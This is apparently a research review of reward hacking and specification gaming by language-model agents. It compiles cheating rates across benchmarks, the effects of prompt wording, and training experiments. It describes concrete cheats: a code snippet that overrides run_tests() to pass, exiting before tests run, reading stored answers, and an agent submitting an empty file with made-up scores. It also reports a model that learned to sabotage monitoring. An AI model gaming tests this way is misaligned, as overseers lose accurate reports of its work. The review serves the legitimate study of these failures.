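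NIST's figures cover only cheating that succeeded. They would leave out o3's search for stored contest answers, which METR counted even though there were no answers to find. Any other method that counts only passes would also miss failed attempts.

### Three percentages from the same runs

A rate also depends on what the researchers divide by. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues (2026) gave 22 models 23 puzzles from Cybench, a security benchmark in which the agent must exploit a weakness to find a hidden string. They counted an agent as cheating if it looked up a published solution or read the answer out of the machine it was working on. When not told to avoid cheating, agents succeeded in 210 of 506 runs and cheated in 78 of those successes. That is 15% of runs, or 37% of successes. Including failed attempts at cheating raises the share of runs to 33%.

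Earlier figures for the same benchmark were far lower. Hamin and Edelman found successful cheating in 0.3% of their Cybench logs, and Kouremetis and colleagues cite another audit that found cheating in 3.4% of successful runs. Different denominators can't explain the whole gap, since 15% of runs is still about fifty times 0.3%. Kouremetis and colleagues looked for more kinds of cheating, and they ran the models without the warnings that other evaluations may include. They also cite the UK's AI Security Institute, which found that every model it tested on security tasks tried to cheat at least once, though this doesn't show how often the models cheat.

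Hamin and Edelman describe their rates as lower bounds. On SWE-bench Verified, a selection of SWE-bench tasks, they found contamination in 0.1% of logs and grader gaming in 0.2%. On an internal security benchmark, they found grader gaming in 4.8% of logs, with agents crashing the target server instead of exploiting the intended weakness.

### Rates for models of 2025 and 2026

In 2025, METR reported that an early version of o3 gamed 8 of 1,087 runs (0.7%) on HCAST, a broad set of mostly software tasks, and 39 of 128 runs (30%) on RE-Bench, a small set of AI research tasks. METR says the rate was more than 43 times as high on RE-Bench, but these counts give about 41. All 39 RE-Bench cases came from three tasks. One of these asked the agent to speed up a program for fine-tuning language models, and o3 gamed it in all 21 runs, for example by computing the result in advance and storing it.

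METR suggests that o3 gamed RE-Bench more because it could see the whole scoring function there, which made it easier to bypass and may have drawn the model's attention to that option. The RE-Bench tasks may also be harder. Some of the 41-fold difference may also come from how closely METR looked for gaming. On HCAST, METR had another model read the runs and then checked the suspicious ones by hand. On RE-Bench, it inspected unusually high scores, then read every run of the three tasks where it had found gaming, and found many failed attempts. When METR tried both approaches on one set of runs by an older Claude model, they found five cases in total, only two of which turned up in both searches.

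GPT-5's pass rate in *ImpossibleBench* varies widely with the kind of task. The model passed 76% of the one-off impossible tasks from SWE-bench and 54% of the conflicting ones, but only 2.9% of the one-off tasks from LiveCodeBench. The SWE-bench tasks involve many files, and the agents had more tools for them.

Newer models still pass impossible tests. *Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026), a preprint from a small company, reports results for three Anthropic models on the LiveCodeBench tasks. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed 39 of 180 (21.7%), Claude Opus 5.5 passed 5 of 180 (2.8%) and Claude Haiku 5.5 passed 2 of 120 (1.7%). All of these passes came on one-off tasks, where a single special case is enough to pass. Sonnet's pass rate on those tasks alone was 43%.

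Gomez tested eight models from 2026 on nine LiveCodeBench problems with faulty tests, some of which reject correct answers. The models gamed the tests in 85 of 360 runs (23.6%), hard-coding in 50 and editing the test files in 35. This average overstates the rate for current models in general, because Gomez had dropped six others that gamed fewer than 8% of runs in a first screening. On nine comparison problems with sound tests, the rate was close to zero. In *EvilGenie*, Codex likewise hard-coded four of the nine problems with faulty tests but only one of the 145 with sound tests.

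| Study | Model | Tasks | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | o3, early version | HCAST | 0.7% |
| METR | o3, early version | RE-Bench | 30% |
| *ImpossibleBench* | GPT-5 | SWE-bench, one-off impossible | 76% |
| *ImpossibleBench* | GPT-5 | LiveCodeBench, one-off impossible | 2.9% |
| *EvilGenie* | Codex with GPT-5 | LiveCodeBench, sound tests | 0.7% |
| *EvilGenie* | Codex with GPT-5 | LiveCodeBench, faulty tests | 44% |
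| Gomez | Eight models of 2026 | LiveCodeBench, faulty tests | 23.6% |
| Ghosh | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | LiveCodeBench, both kinds of impossible | 21.7% |

The four rows for GPT-5 show that a single number is a poor summary of a model's behavior. Agents usually finish a task honestly when they can, and most of the high rates come from tasks that block honest completion. Gomez sees the same pattern in a 2026 OpenAI security evaluation whose agents broke into another company's systems. Tasks that no model had ever solved made up 22% of that evaluation but 93% of the agents' discussion on a message channel they had improvised.

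### How much the prompt changes

Zhong and colleagues tried four prompts on LiveCodeBench tasks whose tests conflicted with the description. The loosest prompt told the agent to follow the description and pass all the tests. No agent could do both, so one that passed the tests had at least obeyed half of its instructions. The strictest told the agent to stop and explain if it found a flawed test. Switching from the loosest prompt to the strictest cut the rate of gaming the tests from 92% to 1% for GPT-5 and from above 85% to 33% for o3.

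METR had less success with o3. It ran o3 20 times with each of five prompts on the task of speeding up the fine-tuning program, and checked whether the first response contained a plan to game the task. With the original prompt, 16 of the 20 responses did. The number was 19 when METR asked for methods the designer probably intended, 16 when it asked o3 not to cheat, and 14 when it asked o3 not to reward hack. It was also 14 when METR said the work would help Alzheimer's researchers and asked for no shortcuts. Twenty runs are too few to rank these instructions, but none of them solved the problem. *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results*, a one-week project from an AI safety course, describes a repeat in which o3 gamed all ten runs at first, and three of ten after a more situational instruction.

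Gomez found that the agent gamed tests least often when it had both a written policy against gaming and a tool for reporting faulty tests. The tool alone reduced the rate of gaming from 23.6% to 15.0%, the policy alone reduced it to 9.7%, and the two together reduced it to 5.3%, with no measurable loss in problems solved. Adding a single sentence against gaming to the prompt reduced the rate only to 16.9%.

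Prompts affect how often models game tests so much that readers can learn almost nothing about training by comparing rates from two studies. For a useful comparison, researchers have to give different models the same tasks in the same words.

### Models with more and less reinforcement learning

Kei had proposed comparing reasoning models with the models they were built from. Two studies from 2026 come close to this.

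*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on tasks such as searching logs, speeding up programs and reconstructing damaged files. Every task could be solved honestly, but also had a shortcut of the kind ordinary test setups leave open, such as a readable file of answers. The rate of taking shortcuts ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. In one run, R1-Zero had to train a model and report how well it performed. It read the script that would check its submission, noticed that the script never loaded the trained model, and submitted an empty file along with made-up scores. In its written reasoning, it described this as "prioritizing producing a valid submission given time constraints".

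The Chinese company DeepSeek built R1-Zero and DeepSeek-V3 from the same pretrained model. It trained R1-Zero directly with reinforcement learning, without SFT, while Thaman describes V3's later training as focused on SFT. V3's rate was 0.6%, and R1-Zero's was 23 times as high.

The direction of this result is more convincing than its size. Given Thaman's sample sizes, V3's 0.6% amounts to one or two gamed episodes. Thaman also reports rates for four task families, but V3's would come to less than one gamed episode per family, so only the overall rate is usable. The 95% confidence intervals are 0.1% to 2.6% for V3 and 10.0% to 18.5% for R1-Zero, so R1-Zero's rate could be as little as four times V3's.

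Thaman calls the comparison observational because the two models differ in everything DeepSeek did to them after pretraining. R1-Zero had more reinforcement learning, but it also skipped supervised fine-tuning on examples of good answers, which could be part of the reason it cheats. V3 also went through a stage of reinforcement learning after supervised fine-tuning, according to DeepSeek's technical report.

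Thaman's other comparisons have the same problem. OpenAI's chat model GPT-4o had a rate of 0.9%, while its reasoning models had rates from 6.8% for o1 to 11.8% for o3. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash had a rate of 0.8% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 4.6%. But Thaman acknowledges that GPT-4o, Gemini Flash and the Claude 4.5 models were also trained with reinforcement learning. Chat models have usually been through reinforcement learning from human feedback. These comparisons are therefore between models with different amounts and kinds of reinforcement learning, and none includes a model trained without it.

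Among Anthropic's models, Thaman compares Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had a gaming rate of 0%, with the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had a rate of 3.9%, and treats the older model as more reasoning-oriented. That distinction is hard to accept because both models can reason at length before answering. *EvilGenie* found that gaming declined over Anthropic's successive reasoning models, which suggests that the company got better at preventing it while still using reinforcement learning.

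### Four pairs, before and after

Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, tested four pairs of models with public weights, each pair made up of a model and a version of it trained further for reasoning. They used eight settings, three of which they class as coding. In one, a programming problem comes with a wrong test. In another, a sales assistant can reach its quota only by recording an invalid sale. They wanted more variety than earlier work offered. Palisade Research had reported that reasoning models including o1-preview and DeepSeek R1 gamed a chess setup, but this was a single toy setting, and some people dispute calling the result hacking.

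The second model gamed more than the first in all four pairs, by 32% to 170%. These are relative increases, so a model that gamed 10% of the time before the training would do so 13% to 27% of the time afterwards. The average increase was 301% in the coding settings and 43% in the others. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues note that much of the reasoning training used coding problems. The models may have gamed tests during that training and been rewarded for it, or they may have solved the problems honestly but learned habits of reasoning that lead to gaming elsewhere.

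In one of the pairs, DeepSeek-R1 gamed the tasks 56% more often than DeepSeek-V3, far below the 23-fold difference between V3 and R1-Zero. Unlike R1-Zero, R1 also had some supervised fine-tuning, and the two studies used different tasks. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues also chose settings where gaming takes little skill, which gives a model like V3 more chances to do it. Both studies support the claim that reinforcement learning raises the rate, but their estimates of the increase differ widely.

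The pair most relevant to models trained without a reward comes from the OLMo family of open models. The first model, OLMo-3-32B-Think-SFT, gamed the tasks even though it had been through only pretraining and SFT, with no reinforcement learning. Further training with DPO and reinforcement learning raised the rate by 32%, so the SFT model was already at about three quarters of the final rate (1 ÷ 1.32 ≈ 0.76). Some of the remaining quarter may be due to DPO rather than reinforcement learning.

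This is good evidence that a model can game tasks without having received a reward itself. It is weaker evidence that gaming would occur if no model had been trained with reinforcement learning. The OLMo model fits case D, but its SFT examples came from QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, which don't fit because they were trained with reinforcement learning. If those examples contained gaming, or a way of reasoning that tends to lead to it, the OLMo model could have learned either by imitation.

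### Ability and difficulty

Reasoning training also makes models more capable, which can raise or lower the rate. More capable models find more shortcuts but need them less often. On impossible tests, every model needs a shortcut to pass, and Zhong and colleagues generally found that more capable models cheated more. In *SpecBench*, where models could succeed honestly, the weaker models had larger gaps.

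A model can look honest because it is unable to either solve a task or cheat on it. DeepSeek-R1-0528, a reasoning model, was the only one of the 22 models that Kouremetis and colleagues never caught cheating, but it also solved just 2 of its 69 puzzles across the three prompts they tried.

This affects the before-and-after pairs too. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues report that the earlier models had trouble getting far enough in the more complicated settings to game them. Their example is a data-entry task in which the agent can invent an answer for a missing question. Data entry is one of the three coding settings, so part of the 301% increase in those settings probably reflects better skills rather than a greater tendency to cheat.

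Capability explains less of the difference in gaming rates in Thaman's results. V3 and R1-Zero completed similar shares of the tasks, 77.8% and 81.2%. Claude Opus 4.5 and o3 both completed about 88%, but Opus 4.5 never gamed a standard task, while o3 did so 11.8% of the time.

Every model gamed the tests more often when the tasks were harder. Thaman wrote harder versions of the tasks that kept the same shortcuts but raised the median number of tool calls in an honest solution from 12 to 23. V3's rate rose from 0.6% to 3.9% and R1-Zero's from 13.9% to 22.3%, so the ratio between them fell from 23 to less than 6. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 rose from 0% to 1.8% and 1.2%, although neither increase is significant on its own. Even a model with little reinforcement learning, or one that its developer has trained to behave well, games tests more when an honest solution takes more work.

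How much a model reasons before answering may also affect how often it games tests. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues ran six models at low and high reasoning effort, and all six gamed more at high effort, though the error bars overlapped for three. Each model had the same weights at both settings, so training can't explain the difference. But the two Claude models gamed at least as much with reasoning switched off as at any other setting, which counts against the idea that more reasoning simply leads to more gaming.

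These comparisons don't show what the models learned from their rewards. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues ask how much of the gaming they saw generalises from exploits that training reinforced, as METR assumed for o3, and how much comes from the general style of reasoning that reinforcement learning produces. They couldn't answer this for the leading commercial models because they had no access to those models' training environments or records.

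## Can a model learn to game tests without being rewarded for it?

Comparing released models can't show what any one of them learned from its rewards, because the models differ in too many ways. Several groups have therefore trained their own models, changing one part of the training and counting how often the resulting model cheats.

### Rewards that pay for cheating

The cleanest of these comparisons uses Qwen3-4B, a small model from Alibaba. In *Steering RL Training*, researchers rewarded it for solving medium and hard problems from the programming site LeetCode. The prompt mentioned briefly that a function called `run_tests()` would evaluate the solution. In one version of the environment, a model that defined its own function of that name replaced the real one. One of the problems asks for the median of two sorted lists, and a cheating answer could be as short as this:

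```python
class Solution:
    def findMedianSortedArrays(self, nums1, nums2):
        return 0

def run_tests():
    pass
```

Before reinforcement learning, the model cheated this way, or tried to, in 0.09% of its answers. After 200 training steps with the loophole open, it cheated successfully about 79% of the time. A copy trained with the loophole closed cheated about 0% of the time. Both copies could use the loophole in the final check, so the difference came from what they had learned. The check also gave the evaluation function various names, so the model could not have merely memorised one.

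Some of the model's replacement test functions did nothing, some printed values without comparing them, and some used a home-made comparison that never raised an error. In another 14% of answers, the model wrote a correct solution that would have passed the real tests, but replaced the test function anyway.

OpenAI saw much the same thing while training what was then its most advanced model. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga et al., 2025) describes an agent that had to add features to software until all the unit tests passed. The agent learned to exit the program before all the tests had run, and to raise a special exception that makes the testing software skip a test. Both tricks spread to nearly every training environment, and both became much rarer once the team fixed the bugs that allowed them.

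In a separate experiment, Baker and colleagues trained a less advanced model in environments where it could edit the tests but was instructed not to. They counted a solution as cheating if it passed the edited tests but failed the original ones. The share of cheating solutions rose steadily during training.

*Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* also plots performance on SWE-bench Verified over training with and without the Qwen team's block on the commands that agents had used to download official repairs. Rogero reads these plots as some evidence that successful cheating reinforces itself. They are weaker evidence than the Qwen3-4B experiment because they show benchmark scores, not rates of cheating. The block also stops downloads when agents attempt them, so it would reduce successful cheating even if agents tried just as often. To separate this effect from a change in the agents' tendency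 to cheat, the team would have to test both models with the block removed.

Anthropic ran a similar experiment on coding environments from its real training. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues gave a pretrained model information about possible hacks, in documents or prompts, and then trained it with reinforcement learning. The model learned to hack. According to Rogero, it also became much more likely to deceive, to disrupt monitoring and to sabotage safety research. Training had rewarded the model for passing tests, not for sabotage, so a model can acquire bad behaviour that was never directly rewarded.

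Models don't always learn to cheat when cheating is rewarded. EleutherAI built about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of exploitable checker, and trained Qwen 3 models with 8 and 14 billion weights on them. Unless prompted to look for hacks, the models learned to cheat very slowly, if at all. Some of the apparent cheats were genuine attempts at a solution that had bugs but passed weak tests.

One likely reason is that reinforcement learning can strengthen only what a model tries. Qwen3-4B initially tried to replace the test function about once in 1,100 answers, which was often enough for training to reinforce it. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) supports this explanation. It describes four open models that were first trained on documents about how their code would be run and tested. All four then learned to cheat during reinforcement learning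 on coding problems, although the prompts didn't mention hacking.

### Examples of cheating

A model can also learn to game tests by imitation. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the base version of Qwen-2-7B, which hadn't been through the later stages of training, on simple Python problems. Each problem came with one visible test and a solution that hard-coded the answer to that test. On new problems, the model learned to write code that passed the visible test but failed two hidden ones. The researchers had chosen examples that cheat, but nobody had rewarded the model or selected among its own attempts, which makes this the most direct evidence that a model can learn to game tests without a reward.

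*School of Reward Hacks* (Taylor, Chua and colleagues, 2025), the source of the haiku made of nature words, fine-tuned models on a more varied set of over a thousand examples of gaming small tasks. The models then gamed other kinds of tasks too. EleutherAI tried fine-tuning after its attempts with reinforcement learning, and got a mixed result. It trained models on 371 examples covering 13 kinds of exploit, then tested them on 13 other kinds. When the prompt asked for hacks, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI, each found about 35% of them. Without that request, GPT-OSS still cheated in about 25% of cases, but Qwen cheated in under 5%.

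Both models had been through reinforcement learning before EleutherAI fine-tuned them. The experiment shows that cheating can spread to new exploits without a reward during fine-tuning, but it does not rule out an effect from earlier rewards. Those rewards may help explain why the two models responded so differently to the same examples.

Developers don't usually intend to train models on cheating, but examples of it can get through their filters. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) studies this with an arithmetic game where a model must combine given numbers to reach a target. The model receives one file with the problem and another with the test. It can solve the problem, change the numbers or the target, or rewrite the test to always return true.

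Khalifa and colleagues collected about 16,000 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini and kept the 15,599 that passed the test. About 1.2% of these had passed by cheating. Models fine-tuned on the whole set almost never cheated. But when the researchers then trained them with reinforcement learning, using the test result as the reward, several began cheating within 100 steps. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct ended up cheating in 96% of its answers. When the researchers used reinforcement learning without the fine-tuning, only two of the eight models they tried learned to cheat.

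In this experiment, imitation made cheating just common enough for training on the faulty reward to reinforce it. With the number of examples fixed at 2,000, three small models generally started cheating sooner when 10% or 20% of the examples were cheats than when 5% were. But Llama 3.1-8B hardly ever cheated, even after fine-tuning on the contaminated examples and then training on the faulty reward.

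This fine-tuning included a hidden selection step, because the filter kept any attempt that passed the test. The attempts came from o4-mini, which OpenAI had trained with reinforcement learning, rather than from the models being fine-tuned. If o4-mini learned to cheat from its own rewards, the other models learned to cheat by imitating it.

### Documents about cheating

Even text that describes cheating without demonstrating it can affect a model's behavior. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write two collections of invented documents, one in which Claude often hacks its rewards and one in which it never does. The researchers continued pretraining several Anthropic models on one collection or the other, then gave them tasks with an incentive to game a measure.

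In the largest model of one series, the rate of gaming rose from 4.7% to 9.1% after training on the documents about a cheating Claude, and fell to 3.5% after training on those about an honest one. In a Haiku model, one of Anthropic's smaller models, it rose from 4.1% to 7.2% with the first set and fell to 2.9% with the second. The models received no reward at this stage. However, many of the tasks asked for reviews or marketing plans, and a response could count as gaming just for using pretentious language.

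The effect on coding was much smaller. Hu and colleagues showed the Haiku models the program that would grade their Python code, including comments pointing out that a submission could overwrite the test function. The model trained on the documents about cheating tried to overwrite it in 0.09% of cases and succeeded in 0.03%. A model that had seen neither collection tried in 0.02%. These models had also had some reinforcement learning, which rewarded only the format of their answers. After further, more realistic training, the rate of test overwriting was zero or statistically indistinguishable from zero.

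The documents may still matter if a model is later trained with a faulty reward. In a further experiment, Hu and colleagues trained models on the documents, then fine-tuned them to be helpful, after which the models showed very little reward-seeking behavior. The researchers then trained them in a toy environment that encouraged hacking, and all the models hacked more. Those trained on documents about Claude cheating also reasoned about reward much more often.

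### Honest answers that teach cheating

In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, a model learned to cheat from examples that all ended in an honest solution. The researchers gave GPT-4o-mini simple programming problems, each with one incorrect test. In the system prompt, they urged it to pass the tests even if this meant special-casing the incorrect one, and warned that it wouldn't be rewarded otherwise. With this prompt, it cheated in 28% of its answers.

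The researchers sampled ten answers per problem, used a judging model to help find honest ones, and checked the results by hand. This left 146 honest solutions, each with the reasoning behind it. They fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on these solutions without the prompt that had encouraged cheating. On new problems of the same kind, the model cheated significantly more often than before. When the researchers kept the prompt during training, the model cheated less.

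The reasoning in the examples may explain the result. In about a third of the honest solutions, the model stated an intention to pass the tests, and in a fifth it noted that one test was wrong. Training without the prompt taught the model to think about the tests even when nobody had told it to. A commenter on the post suggests that the model already gave honest answers readily, so the training changed its reasoning more than its answers, and its later answers followed that reasoning. Training on the solutions alone would test this, and the researchers agreed that the experiment would be valuable.

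The same examples made GPT-4o cheat more, but made GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini cheat less, because those two already cheated often. In every model, though, training with the prompt removed led to more cheating than training with it left in. The researchers think this is almost certainly not why leading models cheat today, since developers don't normally collect answers this way.

This experiment did select among the model's own attempts, but it favoured honest ones. *Steering RL Training* reports a milder version of the effect during reinforcement learning. The researchers used a perfect detector to remove every cheating answer before each update, yet the trained model still cheated 0.9% of the time. Correct answers that needlessly replaced the test function still earned rewards, and they became more common during training. When the researchers penalised cheating answers instead of discarding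 them, the cheating rate stayed at about 0%.

| Experiment | Material that changed the model | Did a reward or selection favour cheating? | Effect on cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Steering RL Training*, loophole open | Its own answers | Yes, the reward | From 0.09% to about 79% |
| Baker and colleagues, editable tests | Its own answers | Yes, the reward | Rose steadily |
| Wichers and colleagues | Hard-coded solutions | Only the researchers' choice of examples | Learned to hard-code |
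| EleutherAI, fine-tuning | Examples of exploits | Only the researchers' choice of examples | About 25% for GPT-OSS and under 5% for Qwen on new exploits |
| Khalifa and colleagues, before reinforcement learning | o4-mini's passing solutions | Yes, the filter let cheats through | Stayed near zero |
| Hu and colleagues, test overwriting | Documents about cheating | No | Attempts at 0.09%, against 0.02% |
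| *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* | Its own honest answers | No, selection favoured honesty | Rose |

### Why would a model without a reward write trivial tests?

The evidence on case D, the model trained only by imitation, is less direct because none of these experiments trained a model on ordinary human code and counted the trivial tests it wrote. Several explanations are plausible, and more than one may apply to the same model.

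The simplest explanation is imitation. If a pretrained model can learn to hard-code from examples of hard-coded solutions, it can presumably learn to write empty tests from public code that contains them. It should then write them about as often as they appear in similar contexts in its training data. Banik and colleagues counted weak checks in agents' tests but not in people's, so we can't tell whether agents are copying a human habit or have developed a worse one. The tests in that study are public, so newer models may also be learning from older ones. If rewards taught one agent to write weak tests, a later model could pick up the habit from code that looks ordinary.

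A model may also write a weak test because it can't work out the correct output. The median of 3, 1 and 2 is easy to find, but the correct output of a mail-handling function or a physics simulation may be much harder. The model can then check only that the function returns something, or record whatever it returns as the expected output. If this is the cause, the model should write stronger tests when given the expected outputs, and its weak tests should be concentrated in code whose behaviour is hard to predict. A model that copies weak tests would be less likely to show this pattern.

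Vague instructions can also lead a model to game tests. A request to "add some tests" doesn't specify what the tests should catch, so a model can satisfy it literally with one that asserts that true is true. Clearer wording sometimes helps a great deal, as it did for GPT-5 on impossible tests. This doesn't rule out GPT-5's training as a cause, because a prompt can also change a habit that was learned in training. In *Steering RL Training*, a prompt explaining that the evaluation function raises an error when a test fails led to a cheating rate of about 21% after training, compared with 79% for the original wording, even though cheating was rewarded in both cases. This comparison is tentative because the clearer prompt was tested in only one run.

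### Persistence learned from sound rewards

Another explanation requires a reward, but not a reward for cheating. *Confusion around the term reward hacking* speculates that rewarding agents for finishing difficult tasks favours those that keep trying after a failure, and that such an agent may try to game the tests when it can't find an honest solution.

Some evidence supports the first half of this explanation. During the Qwen team's reinforcement learning with cheating blocked, the agent's average number of turns rose from 50 to 130. *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* presents this as an ability to work on longer tasks, and because of the block, few of the rewards can have gone to downloaded repairs. The report doesn't say whether the more persistent agent was also more likely to game an impossible test.

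The Qwen3-4B experiment gives some evidence against the second half. The copy trained with the loophole closed had a sound reward, and it cheated about 0% of the time when the loophole was later open. But the model was small and answered each problem once, without reasoning at length first, so it had little opportunity to learn or show persistence. A better experiment would be to train an agent on long, difficult tasks with secure tests, then compare how it and the model from before that training handle tasks that nobody can finish honestly.

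Rewarded persistence can't directly explain case D, since that model wasn't trained with rewards. It could still have learned persistence by imitating recorded sessions of an agent that was. A commenter on *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* suggests that other habits of reasoning could have the same effect, such as thinking about how one will be evaluated or backtracking when an approach fails.

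### Asking for the hack during training

Wichers and colleagues tried to train a model on hard-coded solutions without teaching it to hard-code. They changed the prompts instead of removing the solutions from the data. Their method, inoculation prompting, adds an instruction to each training example that asks for the unwanted behaviour. For example, the prompt might request code that works only on the given test and fails on all other inputs. When people use the model, they leave this instruction out.

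To see why this might work, suppose that a model hard-codes the median function in 1% of its answers to a plain request, but in 90% when the prompt asks for hard-coding. Training it to imitate a hard-coded solution lowers −log *p*(solution | prompt). If we treat all hard-coded versions as one solution, this loss starts at −log 0.01, or about 4.6, with the plain prompt. Lowering it takes a large change to the model, which makes hard-coding more likely in response to plain requests. With the instruction added, the loss starts at −log 0.9, or about 0.1. The model already writes such solutions most of the time when given that prompt, so training on one changes it little.

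In the hard-coding experiment, inoculation reduced cheating and increased the share of correct solutions. With two of the four instructions, the model did better than before training, even though every solution it was trained on was hard-coded. It had presumably learned to follow instructions and write proper Python without learning to cheat by default. Unrelated instructions, such as not to write code in C#, worked much worse, so the effect wasn't just caused by changing the prompt between training and use.

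The calculation above predicts that an instruction should work better the more strongly it brings out the behaviour before training. Wichers and colleagues found a moderate correlation (0.57) between the two for hard-coding in the Mixtral model. But in the Qwen base model, some instructions worked very well even though none brought out any hard-coding before training. The calculation therefore can't be the whole explanation, and Rogero says it is poorly understood why the method works.

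Inoculation is also less reliable than these results suggest. *Steering RL Training* tried it during reinforcement learning and found only partial protection. In some runs, the model still learned to cheat almost completely. The most protective instruction also reduced coding performance the most. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) tested a GPT-4.1 model that had been fine-tuned on insecure code with a prompt calling it a malicious, evil assistant. The model still misbehaved under some other system prompts, including harmless ones, so inoculation had hidden the bad behaviour in certain contexts without removing it.

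The models trained with and without inoculation saw the same solutions under different prompts, yet one learned to hard-code much more than the other. *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* shows the reverse case, in which removing an encouragement to cheat from the training prompts led a model to cheat more, even though every solution was honest. What a model learns from an output depends on what the prompt seemed to request. A developer who finds hard-coded solutions in the training data, or finds that they were rewarded, therefore still needs to know which prompts they answered.

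### What would settle the cause for one model?

The best evidence would come from retraining. A developer could start from the same earlier version of the model, close the loopholes in the reward or remove the cheating examples from the SFT data, and then test the results on the same tasks. Khalifa and colleagues could do much of this because their models were small and their task allowed an exact check of every answer. They found that several models learned to cheat only when they had both contaminated examples and a faulty reward. The cheating in those models can't be attributed to imitation or reward alone, because removing either one would have prevented most of it.

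Retraining Qwen3-4B takes about three hours on four high-end graphics processors, so outsiders can afford to do it. They can't retrain a leading commercial model, and its developer would need a strong reason to repeat such an expensive process. It would be cheaper for the developer to test every saved version from a single training run. The developer could start by checking the examples if cheating appears during SFT, or the rewards if it rises during reinforcement learning. But a rise during reinforcement learning could come from rewarded cheating or from persistence, so the developer would also have to check what behavior had been rewarded.

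Even complete training records aren't enough to settle whether a model can learn to game tests without being rewarded for it. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) proves that nobody can tell which rewarded answers were hacks from the prompts, answers, test results and the model's probabilities alone. Identifying the hacks requires independent information about which answers were correct, for example from reading the code or running it on new inputs.

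Developers can at least check for hacks during training. Baker and colleagues had GPT-4o read an agent's sessions during training. It caught 95% of the uses of the two widespread tricks when it could see the agent's written reasoning, and 60% when it saw only the actions and output. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on a model from the Chinese company Xiaomi, includes cases from software repair in which the agent said it would download newer code and then did. The developers used such cases to remove leaked solutions and restrict network access, then had an agent look for remaining hacks.

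Developers of many commercial models don't publish earlier versions or the training data, and they may show only a summary of the model's reasoning. Open weights help outsiders compare versions but don't include the rewards used in training. OLMo's developers released both of the versions that Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared. Even so, finding out why the SFT version games tests would also require the training records of the two models that supplied its examples.

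## What goes wrong when "reward" and similar words are used loosely?

Calling a model's behaviour "reward hacking" is not evidence that the model wants reward, or that a faulty reward taught it to cheat. Either may be true of a particular model, but outsiders can rarely find out why a commercial model games tests, so they are tempted to infer the cause from the name.

AI researchers have complained about misleading names for fifty years. In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, McDermott (1976) criticised programmers who label parts of their programs with words like "UNDERSTAND" and "GOAL". The blog post *wishful mnemonics* (2023) reproduces the passage and takes its title from his phrase for such labels. A researcher who calls the main loop of his program "UNDERSTAND" assumes what he has to prove, and may mislead himself most of all. McDermott advised him to call it "G0034"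 and see whether he could still convince anyone that it understood something. The essay *Truly Part of You* gives another of his examples, a program that represents happiness by linking the symbol HAPPINESS to the symbol STATE-OF-MIND. Once STATE-OF-MIND is renamed G1073, the program no longer seems to represent anything about happiness.

The same test works on "reward". Suppose we call the number that reinforcement learning uses to change a model's weights G0034. "Hard-coding the median function raised G0034 in training, so the model now does it more often" is still a clear claim, which the developer could check in case A. "The model wants G0034" sounds like a surprising claim that needs evidence. In case B, where a model deletes a user's failing test, "the model hacked its G0034" makes no sense because that session had no such number.

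*Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (Lipton and Steinhardt, 2018) describes several ways in which papers mislead readers with words, and most of them apply to "reward hacking". Some technical terms have everyday connotations that nobody has argued for, as "reward" suggests pleasure and "hacking" suggests a break-in. Other terms have a precise meaning but are also used loosely, as when people call a benchmark score a reward. The paper also warns about "suitcase words", Marvin Minsky's name for words that combine several meanings. Two papers that use the same suitcase word may seem to discuss the same thing when they don't.

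Other words for what language models do have similar problems. "Hallucination" suggests disordered perception, but a model that invents a citation hasn't perceived anything. Envisioning's *wishful mnemonics* (2026), a glossary entry, traces the recent return of McDermott's phrase to Melanie Mitchell's writing on "reasoning" models. Calling them that assumes the text they write before answering is reasoning.

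### Does a model that games tests want reward?

Alex Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) argued that reward changes the network that produces an agent's behaviour, and that the resulting agent need not care about reward at all. This contradicted a belief then common among people worried about AI, that reinforcement learning produces systems that pursue reward more or less by definition. Turner proposed replacing "reward", which he called a "suggestive word", with "cognition-updater", although "cognition" has connotations of its own and "weight-updater" would have been plainer.

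When language models began conspicuously gaming tests in 2025, people asked Turner whether they had proved him wrong. He answered that the 2016 definition of reward hacking covered two different behaviours. In reward optimisation, a system tries to increase the reward signal for its own sake, for example by overwriting its reward function to always return the largest possible number. In specification gaming, it finds an unintended way to produce output that scores well, such as hard-coding the answers to unit tests. His essay was about reward optimisation, and he thought the behaviour people had seen in models was "basically pure specification gaming".

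Turner had nearly made the same mistake. He had drafted a post admitting that some of his predictions had failed before he remembered that the essay wasn't about specification gaming. He blamed the word "reward" and thought few people would have seen a conflict if everyone had said that models game specifications. His confusion is good evidence that the word misleads, since he knew the essay better than anyone.

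His account of the 2016 paper is fair, since the paper's examples ranged from an evolved circuit to agents that want reward. It is less clear that the recent cases are purely specification gaming.

Turner himself accepts that different motives can produce identical behaviour, and that a model's written reasoning doesn't settle the matter. Suppose a model writes that it should do something "to get higher reward". He gives four possible readings:

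- The model is using "reward" as loose shorthand for doing well.
- It is repeating a pattern from pretraining text, in which AI systems often talk about reward.
- It wants reward as a means to some other goal.
- It values reward for its own sake.

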